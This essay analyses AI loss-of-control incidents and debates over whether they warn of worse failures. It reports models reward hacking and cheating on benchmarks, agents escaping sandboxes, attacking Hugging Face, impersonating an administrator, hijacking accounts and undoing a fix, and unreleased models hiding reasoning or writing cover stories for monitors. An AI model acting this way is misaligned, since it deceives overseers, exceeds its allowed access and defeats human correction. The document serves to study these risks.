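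The study has implications for two of the four quantities, though it measures none of them directly. An erratic agent is likely to stray from its goal during a chain of 20 steps, so its harmful attempts should succeed less often. It should also be easier to stop, because it does not keep returning to the same goal. But an erratic mistake may first appear in live use, whereas testers can find a consistent one by running a test once or twice.

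The conclusion does not extend easily to systems that pursue a proxy. The tests had right answers, and Hägele and colleagues believe the models' training goals fitted those tests reasonably well. Where the training goal is wrong, they expect consistent error to dominate as models improve. The attack on Hugging Face fits this expectation, since hundreds of agents converged on the same aim of satisfying a grader that did not exist. The study's models also predate the attack by about a year, and developers have since built models to work for much longer without losing track of a task.

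### Newer models and older ones

In several comparisons, newer models overstepped less often than older ones, which suggests that greater capability does not by itself make models overstep more. In the *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.5% of the tasks and never exploited a flaw in the scoring. The older GPT-4o completed 79.5% and exploited a flaw in 0.9% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9%. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that cheating on programming problems declined over successive Anthropic reasoning models. On problems with ambiguous requirements, however, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 cheated at a higher rate.

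*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested how models continue from a record of actions that have already gone wrong. Claude 3 Haiku avoided continuing the misconduct in about 58% of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92% and GPT-5.2 in about 94%. Release date predicted the result better than model size did. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better than the larger but slightly older Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the paper suggests that more recent safety training may explain the difference.

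The same experiment had less encouraging results on disclosure. Most models reported the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of cases, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, did so in about 48%. When a model stops misbehaving without reporting what happened, its operator doesn't know that anything needs repair.

In the largest comparison, cheating rose steeply and then fell. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, a study from Scale AI, examined 3,810 runs in which an agent had passed a test to see whether it had earned the pass. They counted a pass as cheating only if they had evidence that the agent had knowingly used an improper method and that this had affected, or was meant to affect, its grade. They then compared models from the same developer on tasks that all of them had passed.

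| Test and developer | Earlier model | Model with the highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% | Fable 5: 73% | Fable 5.1: 11% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, OpenAI | GPT-5.5: 1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 13% | GPT-6 Astra: 0% |

In most cases of cheating, the model found the official solution in the project's stored history. As cheating became more common, newer models cheated on many tasks that older ones had passed honestly. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 70 tasks where GPT-5.1 had not, and the reverse happened once.

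These percentages depend on both how often models cheat and how often cheating succeeds, because the study included only runs that passed. A weak model that tried to find the solution and failed would not be counted as cheating. Some of the rise from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol could therefore reflect greater skill at searching.

Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of the later fall in cheating. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks than Fable 5, but on the 36 it passed, it cheated on 4, while Fable 5 had cheated on 24. A change in the test conditions could explain more of the fall. Luo and colleagues did not ensure that every model had the same access to the internet and the stored history, so they do not attribute the fall to better alignment. GPT-6 Astra cheated on none of its 96 tasks, but its true rate could still be as high as about 4%.

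*Coding or Cheating?* (2026) ran eight models on 20 programming tasks, three times each, and concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in early ones. The 73% for Fable 5 suggests that this result depends on which recent model is tested and what the test lets it access.

Taken together, the comparisons do not show failures increasing smoothly with capability or appearing at a threshold. The frequency of cheating rose and fell between models released close together, so capability cannot be the only influence. Training is the obvious candidate for another influence, but only a comparison under identical conditions could confirm it.

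### Harder tasks for stronger models

Tests that hold the task fixed may give too favourable a picture, because people give harder work to better models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) varied the difficulty of three puzzle games that contained deliberate loopholes, for example by allowing fewer guesses in Wordle. Most models used the loopholes more often as the games got harder. *Coding or Cheating?* reports a similar pattern in programming, where more of the models tended to try cheating on the harder tasks.

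If models cheat mainly when honest work fails, a better model will cheat less on last year's tasks but about as much on the tasks people now give it. That would explain how a developer can see cheating fall from one model to the next while its customers notice no improvement. *EvilGenie* reports a downward trend in cheating but acknowledges that the cheating may only have moved to harder problems.

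*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far agents' work fell short of the real aim on 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to a whole operating system kernel. Agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, as the specification required. The gap between the two scores shows how much the visible tests overstate the program's quality.

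Every model passed nearly all of the visible tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between their pass rates on visible and hidden tests, but none had a gap of zero. For the worst tenth of runs, the gap widened by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in program size. It never exceeded 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines, but reached 100 on tasks of over 25,000 lines, meaning that a program could pass every visible test and no hidden one. Giving agents more time to improve their programs did not reliably close the gap.

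Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which is too broad a use of the term. One agent built a 2,900-line "compiler" that just stored the answers to the tests, but many others wrote genuine features that didn't work together. The gap is still a useful measure of harm, because the customer gets a broken program either way. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation between runs, so the trend is a poor predictor for any single project.

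Corrections can also stop working as models grow. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) applied the same kind of corrective training to models of different sizes that had learned bad behaviour. Among models of 7 to 20 billion parameters, the training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs. At 70 billion parameters, it reduced reward hacking in no runs and on average made it worse. The paper suggests that larger models carry out the behaviour more coherently, which makes it harder to disturb. But the same training reduced emergent misalignment, a broader kind of bad behaviour, in all ten runs with the larger models, so size did not make the models resistant to correction in general. The paper tested too few sizes and runs to show whether the effect on reward hacking reverses gradually or suddenly.

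### Combining the quantities

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to combine several of these measurements in one score. They tested 13 models for misaligned motives, the ability to do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring, then multiplied the three results. Multiplication makes sense if harm requires all three at once, but it also means the score can change much faster than the factors. If each factor doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the score rises eightfold, from about 0.03 to 0.22.

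The models scored between 0.06 and 0.17. Larger models tended to score higher, but among the most capable ones the score no longer followed capability. For instance, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar abilities, but GPT-5.2 failed considerably less often in simulated scenarios, largely because it was less inclined to evade monitoring. Models of similar ability also behaved very differently in the comparisons of cheating.

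Huang and colleagues found that extended reasoning raised the scores for misaligned motives by 18% to 33% in three Qwen models. Migliarini and colleagues had found that reasoning reduced bias towards self-preservation in a smaller Qwen model. Both results can be true, because Huang and colleagues averaged five motives and the largest increase was in a general preference for the interests of AI. But together they rule out any simple claim that more reasoning makes models safer or more dangerous.

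Huang and colleagues tested whether the score predicts failures in 400 simulated cases. They counted a failure when a model completed a harmful task without a monitor noticing, so the failure rate combines overstepping, success and avoiding detection, which is part of what makes a system hard to stop. The correlation was 0.84 across models but only 0.57 for particular scenarios. In some of the published examples, the prompt told the model to pursue the harmful aim, so the failure rate partly measures obedience to bad instructions and is weak evidence of how often a model would overstep unasked.

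The factors may be more useful considered separately than multiplied together. Retraining one model only on the motives where it had scored badly reduced its failure rate from 32% to 25%, with hardly any loss of general ability. Training on all five motives lowered the failure rate by the same amount but reduced general ability more. Giving the monitor information about the kinds of evasion likely from the retrained model brought the rate down to 22%.

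## What present incidents imply about more capable systems

People have eventually stopped or repaired almost every system that has caused an incident. Views differ on what this record implies for systems people might be unable to stop. On the precursor view, today's incidents are small early versions of larger ones, so people can use them as warnings and as practice in responding. On the threshold view, the dangerous failures begin only when a system can prevent people from correcting it, and recoverable incidents reveal little about those failures. On the design view, incidents come mainly from excessive access, tightly connected systems and poor design, and capability matters less.

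Few writers hold just one of these views. Much of the case for the precursor view comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who also raised one of the best objections to it.

### Incidents as early warnings

In writing about AI, a warning shot is an event that reveals a danger while people can still recover from it. OpenAI used the phrase for the attack on Hugging Face and concluded that current models are capable enough for loss-of-control incidents to occur. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call the behaviour they found on X a precursor to more serious scheming. They compare it to the near misses that airlines report so that investigators can find a fault before it causes a crash.

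Present incidents can help people prevent irreversible failures in more capable systems only if small and large failures have the same causes. Failures must also become more severe gradually enough that moderately harmful ones come before irreversible ones, and people must act on what they see.

The argument for shared causes is that the same bad habit does more harm when an agent has access to more. Most of the harm that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found was minor or reversible, which they attribute to agents working mainly with code and data. They expect the same tendencies to do far more damage once agents handle critical infrastructure and financial systems. But many of their incidents look like incompetence. In one, somebody asked an agent managing a cryptocurrency treasury for a small sum, and it sent about $270,000 worth of tokens. A better model would probably not make that mistake,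 so the incident is weak evidence about how better models will behave.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues reply that incompetence becomes a less plausible explanation as models get better at understanding instructions. They suggest tracking whether the share of incidents that look strategic is growing. Incompetence is already a poor explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, because many of the agents understood the limit they were crossing and OpenAI's training had rewarded similar break-ins.

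Christiano argues that AI capabilities will grow gradually. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a world in which AI systems get steadily better at whatever people can measure, such as company profits or the number of reported crimes. People keep repairing the measures until the repairs become too complicated for them to understand, and there may be no single moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong. Some systems fail openly along the way. For example, an automated company might run off with its investors' money. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano adds that developers constantly train models to do impressive things, so any model capable of something spectacular should follow one that has already done something slightly less spectacular.

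He also writes that if people do well at stopping small failures, they "may not get any medium-sized warning shots at all". Monitors and patches remove the failures they can catch, so the next failure anyone notices will have got past all of them. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the Hugging Face attack was a major warning shot and "might be the last one we get".

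People can practise without waiting for an accident. Christiano thinks researchers can use small, purpose-built cases to study in advance how a model might deceive its testers. In April and June 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran timed exercises in which participants responded to a simulated loss of control at an AI laboratory. The exercises showed that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do.

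The premise that people act on warnings is the weakest of the three. A commenter on *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the essayist Gwern's objection that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". An incident that alarms one person looks to another like a minor, easily patched bug. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* considers possible warnings such as AI-caused pandemics and attacks on infrastructure, and concludes that quite possibly none would lead to an adequate response.

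Older technologies give some support to this pessimism. Pilots had fought the A300's autopilot in three serious incidents before the crash at Nagoya, and Knight Capital had already lost millions of dollars to erroneous orders in the year before its collapse. OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. But people did respond after the larger failures. Boeing limited MCAS's authority, and OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. People seem to learn mainly from failures that have already done serious harm, which is tolerable only if they can survive the next failure.

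A warning must also reach people outside the company that received it. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Glyn Moody, Techdirt, 2026) describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it to collaborate on their tasks. In May they began making some edits under a name that looked like an administrator's. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

Critics also distrust the phrase "warning shot" because it makes the company that uses it look good. A Lawfare article on the Hugging Face attack applies the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype", meaning criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims and so advertises its products. The article does not suggest that OpenAI staged the attack. This criticism is a good reason to want outside investigations like METR's, but OpenAI's motives are not evidence of whether later failures will resemble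 this one.

### Failures that begin when correction stops working

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom described what he called a treacherous turn. A system cooperates while it is weak, because people would otherwise switch it off or retrain it, and stops cooperating once it is strong enough to prevent them. The argument has three steps:

1. A system whose goals differ from its operators' goals, and which understands its situation, will behave well while they can still correct it.
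2. Above some level of capability, they can no longer correct it.
3. Good behaviour below that level is therefore poor evidence of good behaviour above it.

A treacherous turn can happen without a plan to deceive anyone. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being useful, and it becomes more useful as it grows more capable. Eventually it can stimulate the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain, which achieves the same goal more fully.

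Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities begin to carry over to fields far outside its training but its good behaviour does not. He compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and it worked through appetites such as hunger and sexual desire. When people became clever enough to understand this, they kept the appetites and invented contraception rather than adopting the goal of leaving descendants.

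According to Soares, the difference arises because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about accurate thinking, while nothing comparable pulls a system towards its developers' goals. In his example, a fictional company trains a model to let certain characters remove it from computer games. The training works in the games but fails once the model is capable enough to act on the reasons to avoid shutdown that almost any goal gives it.

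Christiano thinks the comparison with evolution is weak because developers keep training models as they become more capable, so good behaviour does not have to survive a single jump from low intelligence to high. He prefers a comparison with animal breeding. If breeders had selected humans for friendliness and willingness to be corrected, people today would probably have both qualities, although the method might stop working once abilities far exceeded human ones.

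A commenter on Soares's post raised a different doubt, that scientific skill and the determined pursuit of goals might share a logical structure but arrive at very different times. The commenter compared them to matter and energy, which are fundamentally the same thing, though learning to harness enormous amounts of energy did not soon enable people to manufacture matter in bulk. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, also sets out the opposite claim, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision.

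Evidence from current models is mixed. Claude 4's skills carried over to work as an agent better than its safety training did, which resembles Soares's prediction on a small scale. But the training on ethical advice that Kutasov and colleagues tried did carry over to the blackmail tests. They could fix the behavior because the failure was visible and the model did nothing to prevent retraining. Soares expects neither condition to hold after the sharp left turn.

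### Would a system wait, and could people still correct it?

Christiano also questions whether a dangerous system would stay hidden. He argues that training rewards impressive work, so it should weed out systems that conceal their abilities. This is a good reason to doubt that systems would hide their abilities, but a weaker reason to doubt that they would hide their aims. Christiano pointed out in 2019 that a system that seeks influence has a strong incentive to do well in training, because that is how it gains influence.

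Christiano finds it implausible that people would lose the ability to correct systems at a sharp threshold, because slightly weaker systems would already have transformed research or caused more ordinary disasters before any system could decisively overpower humanity. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* replies that gradual, predictable progress could still end in a jump, since developers may find it hard to stop at a system that can do research by itself but is not yet much more competent than people. A Lawfare review of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) lists what happens before the first superhuman system as one of three questions the book leaves open.

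The most common complaint is that no observation could count against the threshold view, since its holders can dismiss any amount of good behaviour. Soares answers that he named in advance what he would not count as evidence, such as a language model's good answers to moral questions. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could seeing models pass certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. But he can't specify those levels, and he concedes that people who are sceptical now will probably remain so until it is too late. His view is therefore testable in principle, but it gives little help to anyone who must make decisions before a sharp left turn happens.

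The number of warnings depends heavily on how patient a system is. Suppose it acts against its operators only when its chance of success is at least *q*, and it judges that chance accurately. Its first attempt then fails with a probability of at most 1 − *q*, so:

*chance of a failed attempt before the first success ≤ 1 − q*

If *q* is 0.95, people have at most a 5% chance of seeing a failed attempt first. If *q* is 0.2, they have at most an 80% chance. This doesn't require a sudden jump in capability. Similarly, sailors planning a mutiny can win over the crew one at a time, and the captain may notice nothing until they have enough support to take the ship.

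People are more likely to get a warning if systems misjudge their chances of escaping human control. A system that estimates its chance at 95% when it is actually 50% will fail half the time. It also helps if systems differ in patience, because the least patient one tends to act first. Its failure is useful only if people treat it as evidence about the more patient ones.

### Whether clumsy misbehaviour fits the threshold view

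The 2026 agents attacked Hugging Face within days and left a long written record of what they were doing. This is good evidence that they were not waiting to act until nobody could correct them, because agents with that plan would not have behaved this way.

Present incidents are much weaker evidence about later systems than about current ones. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book, that any AI disaster clear enough to serve as a warning will almost necessarily come from an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. They add that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence does not destroy a tenth of the planet. One should expect clumsy failures at this stage both on their account and on the view that present incidents are precursors of more serious ones, so merely observing such failures does little to decide between the two.

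The agents that attacked Hugging Face were highly skilled and were pursuing an aim that OpenAI did not want them to have. In this respect, the attack fits Bostrom's account less well than other aspects of the events do. He imagined years of mishaps, such as crashes of driverless vehicles, that investigators would trace to the poor judgement of weak systems. Mishaps would become rarer as systems became smarter, and people would wrongly conclude that smarter AI is safer. The attack instead made unwanted aims visible before models learned to hide them reliably, so researchers can study them.

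Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that researchers can make much use of evidence from present incidents. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, because they understood every part of the spacecraft. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in the supplement that AI developers merely retrain a model until its bad behaviour becomes rare. That description was too harsh by 2026, because OpenAI and Anthropic had both traced misbehaviour to particular faults in training. But nobody has explained the behaviour of OpenAI's agents in terms of the computations inside them, which would be closer to what NASA's engineers did.

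The supplement also warns that people may draw the wrong lesson. If a model causes harm because someone tricked it, its developer can argue that the solution is a smarter model.

### Accidents of access and design

The design view draws on older work such as *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event leads to the next before anyone can step in. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel showed only that it had received the signal to close. Perrow called such accidents normal because they follow from the system's structure, even if they are rare. He added that safety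 devices can make matters worse by creating new interactions.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, is more hopeful. She treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within its safety limits, and looks for weaknesses in every part of the control loop, including management. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies her method to AI. It examines how AI could cause failures in the controller, the sensors, the delays and the process under control.

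In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. They expect organisations to hand important decisions to a system only after it has proved reliable in less important work. They recommend familiar controls, such as monitoring, circuit breakers and giving each program only the permissions it needs.

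According to this view, access and coupling largely determine how much harm a system does, people control both, and the methods that work now will keep working as models improve.

The incidents strongly support the claim about harm. Shaffer Shane and colleagues describe Kiro, a coding tool that Amazon used internally. Its decision to delete and recreate a computing environment caused a 13-hour outage. If it had only been allowed to propose the change, it would have produced a bad suggestion. One objection is that models with the same access can behave differently, as OpenAI found when it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from identical starting points. A defender of the design view can accept this and reply that good design determines whether the difference matters.

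In Techdirt, Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. This is partly right, because the word suggests a rebellion when the agents at OpenAI were mostly trying to satisfy a grader. But the behaviour is still hard to explain without referring to aims. The same article describes agents that impersonated an administrator, which a badly configured server does not do by itself.

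### Agents that found their own access

The design view is least convincing for agents that obtained access nobody had given them, as OpenAI's did. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also found posts on X about agents that got around restrictions. When an operator revoked one agent's access to the chat service Discord, the agent took over another agent's account and kept posting. A Gemini agent with permission only to plan reportedly started a second agent that could make changes.

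Defenders can reply that these barriers all had flaws, such as the shared software service through which OpenAI's agents reached the internet. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a similar diagnosis by Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks OpenAI relied on a risk assessment from the start of the test and should have reassessed the risk each time the agents gained a new ability.

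Flawed design explains a good deal about these incidents, but it can be blamed too readily. Investigators can find a flaw after any successful break-in, so finding one doesn't show that design mattered more than capability. Whether a barrier is adequate depends on the system it must contain. The sandbox that OpenAI's long-running model escaped had been adequate for earlier models.

The agents also changed the structure that Perrow's theory starts from. Keeping the test runs separate was a standard way to loosen coupling, but the agents connected the runs through their message board. An engineer who had checked the original design for dangerous connections would not have found this one, because it did not exist yet. Barrett and colleagues leave systems with several AI agents for later work. They also set aside alignment and leave open whether their framework could apply to AI with general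 abilities at or above human level.

Christiano identifies another difference from normal accidents. A reactor accident leaves behind nothing that pursues a goal, but after the failure he fears, people would still face capable systems that were seeking influence and that they could not remove. OpenAI's agents showed no sign of seeking influence for its own sake, but they did undo OpenAI's first repair.

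Present methods therefore seem unlikely to keep working without major changes. Researchers told Axios that better security controls alone would not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will have better AI too. They also expect organisations to test systems on minor work first, but this is less reassuring because a system that waited for a better opportunity to misbehave would pass those tests. The design view is not necessarily comforting either. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because no organisation could run them safely enough.

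### Evidence that could separate the views

The three views lead to different expectations.

| | Precursor view | Threshold view | Design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Rises with capability unless people fix the causes | May fall as models learn what people detect | Follows access, connections and amount of use |
| Severity | Moderate failures come before catastrophic ones | Small failures, then possibly a catastrophe with nothing in between | Depends on what the system can reach |
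| Recoverability | Recovery gets gradually slower and more expensive | Recovery works until it suddenly becomes impossible | Depends on backups, delays and isolation |
| Tighter permissions | Help, but less with each stronger model | Help until a model can defeat them, and may give false confidence | Help strong and weak models' operators about equally |

The most practical way to test the design view is to compare how much tighter permissions reduce incidents in older and newer models. Suppose they cut an older model's incidents from 100 to 1 per million tasks. If they cut a newer model's incidents from 200 to 2, the proportional reduction is the same, which supports the design view. If the newer model's incidents fall only to 50, it is getting around many of the restrictions, and capability matters more than the design view implies.

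OpenAI has published parts of such a comparison. The hundredfold drop in attacks under a released product's settings supports the design view, although that test did not isolate the effect of permissions. OpenAI's account of several models meeting the same sandbox barrier points to capability and persistence. A test of several generations of models on the same tasks, at several levels of permission, is still missing.

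Recovery times would help test the precursor view. If that view is right, each generation of models should take somewhat longer and more attempts to stop, given equally good monitoring. The incidents of 2026 cannot show such a trend. AISI stopped its agents within an hour of an alert and OpenAI's first repair failed, but the two organisations had very different systems.

Severity is harder to interpret, because a lack of moderate incidents could mean that safeguards are working or that people have suppressed every failure they can detect, leaving only those they can't. Frequency is ambiguous in the same way. GPT-6 Astra's low rate of cheating on programming tests could mean that its developer improved the model, or that the model learned when cheating gets noticed. To tell these apart, testers would have to compare how a model behaves when it has good reason to think people are watching with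 how it behaves when it has good reason to think they are not. A large gap that grew from one generation to the next would be strong evidence for the threshold view. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence against it, because a capable model might recognise the experiment.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. The sources said these models were difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning entirely or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

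If the sources are right about the cover stories, these models have gone beyond the small falsified records METR found in July, towards the kind of concealment Bostrom predicted. A proponent of the precursor view could reply that researchers detected the concealment, so it serves as a warning. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people "will in fact be able to trick us successfully", and that many existing safety methods would then stop working. This is the threshold view, but it is a prediction about later models. Mills reports that the internal models had not yet surpassed human intellect in virtually every field.

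The article's sources are anonymous, and it gives no failure rates or description of the tests. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models escaped from well-designed sandboxes or from ones with ordinary flaws, which they would need to know to judge the design view. The agreement of so many insiders is still good evidence that the difficulty is real. Some of them thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

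Another proposal was to stop releasing the most powerful models and use them only inside the companies. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI had never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible.
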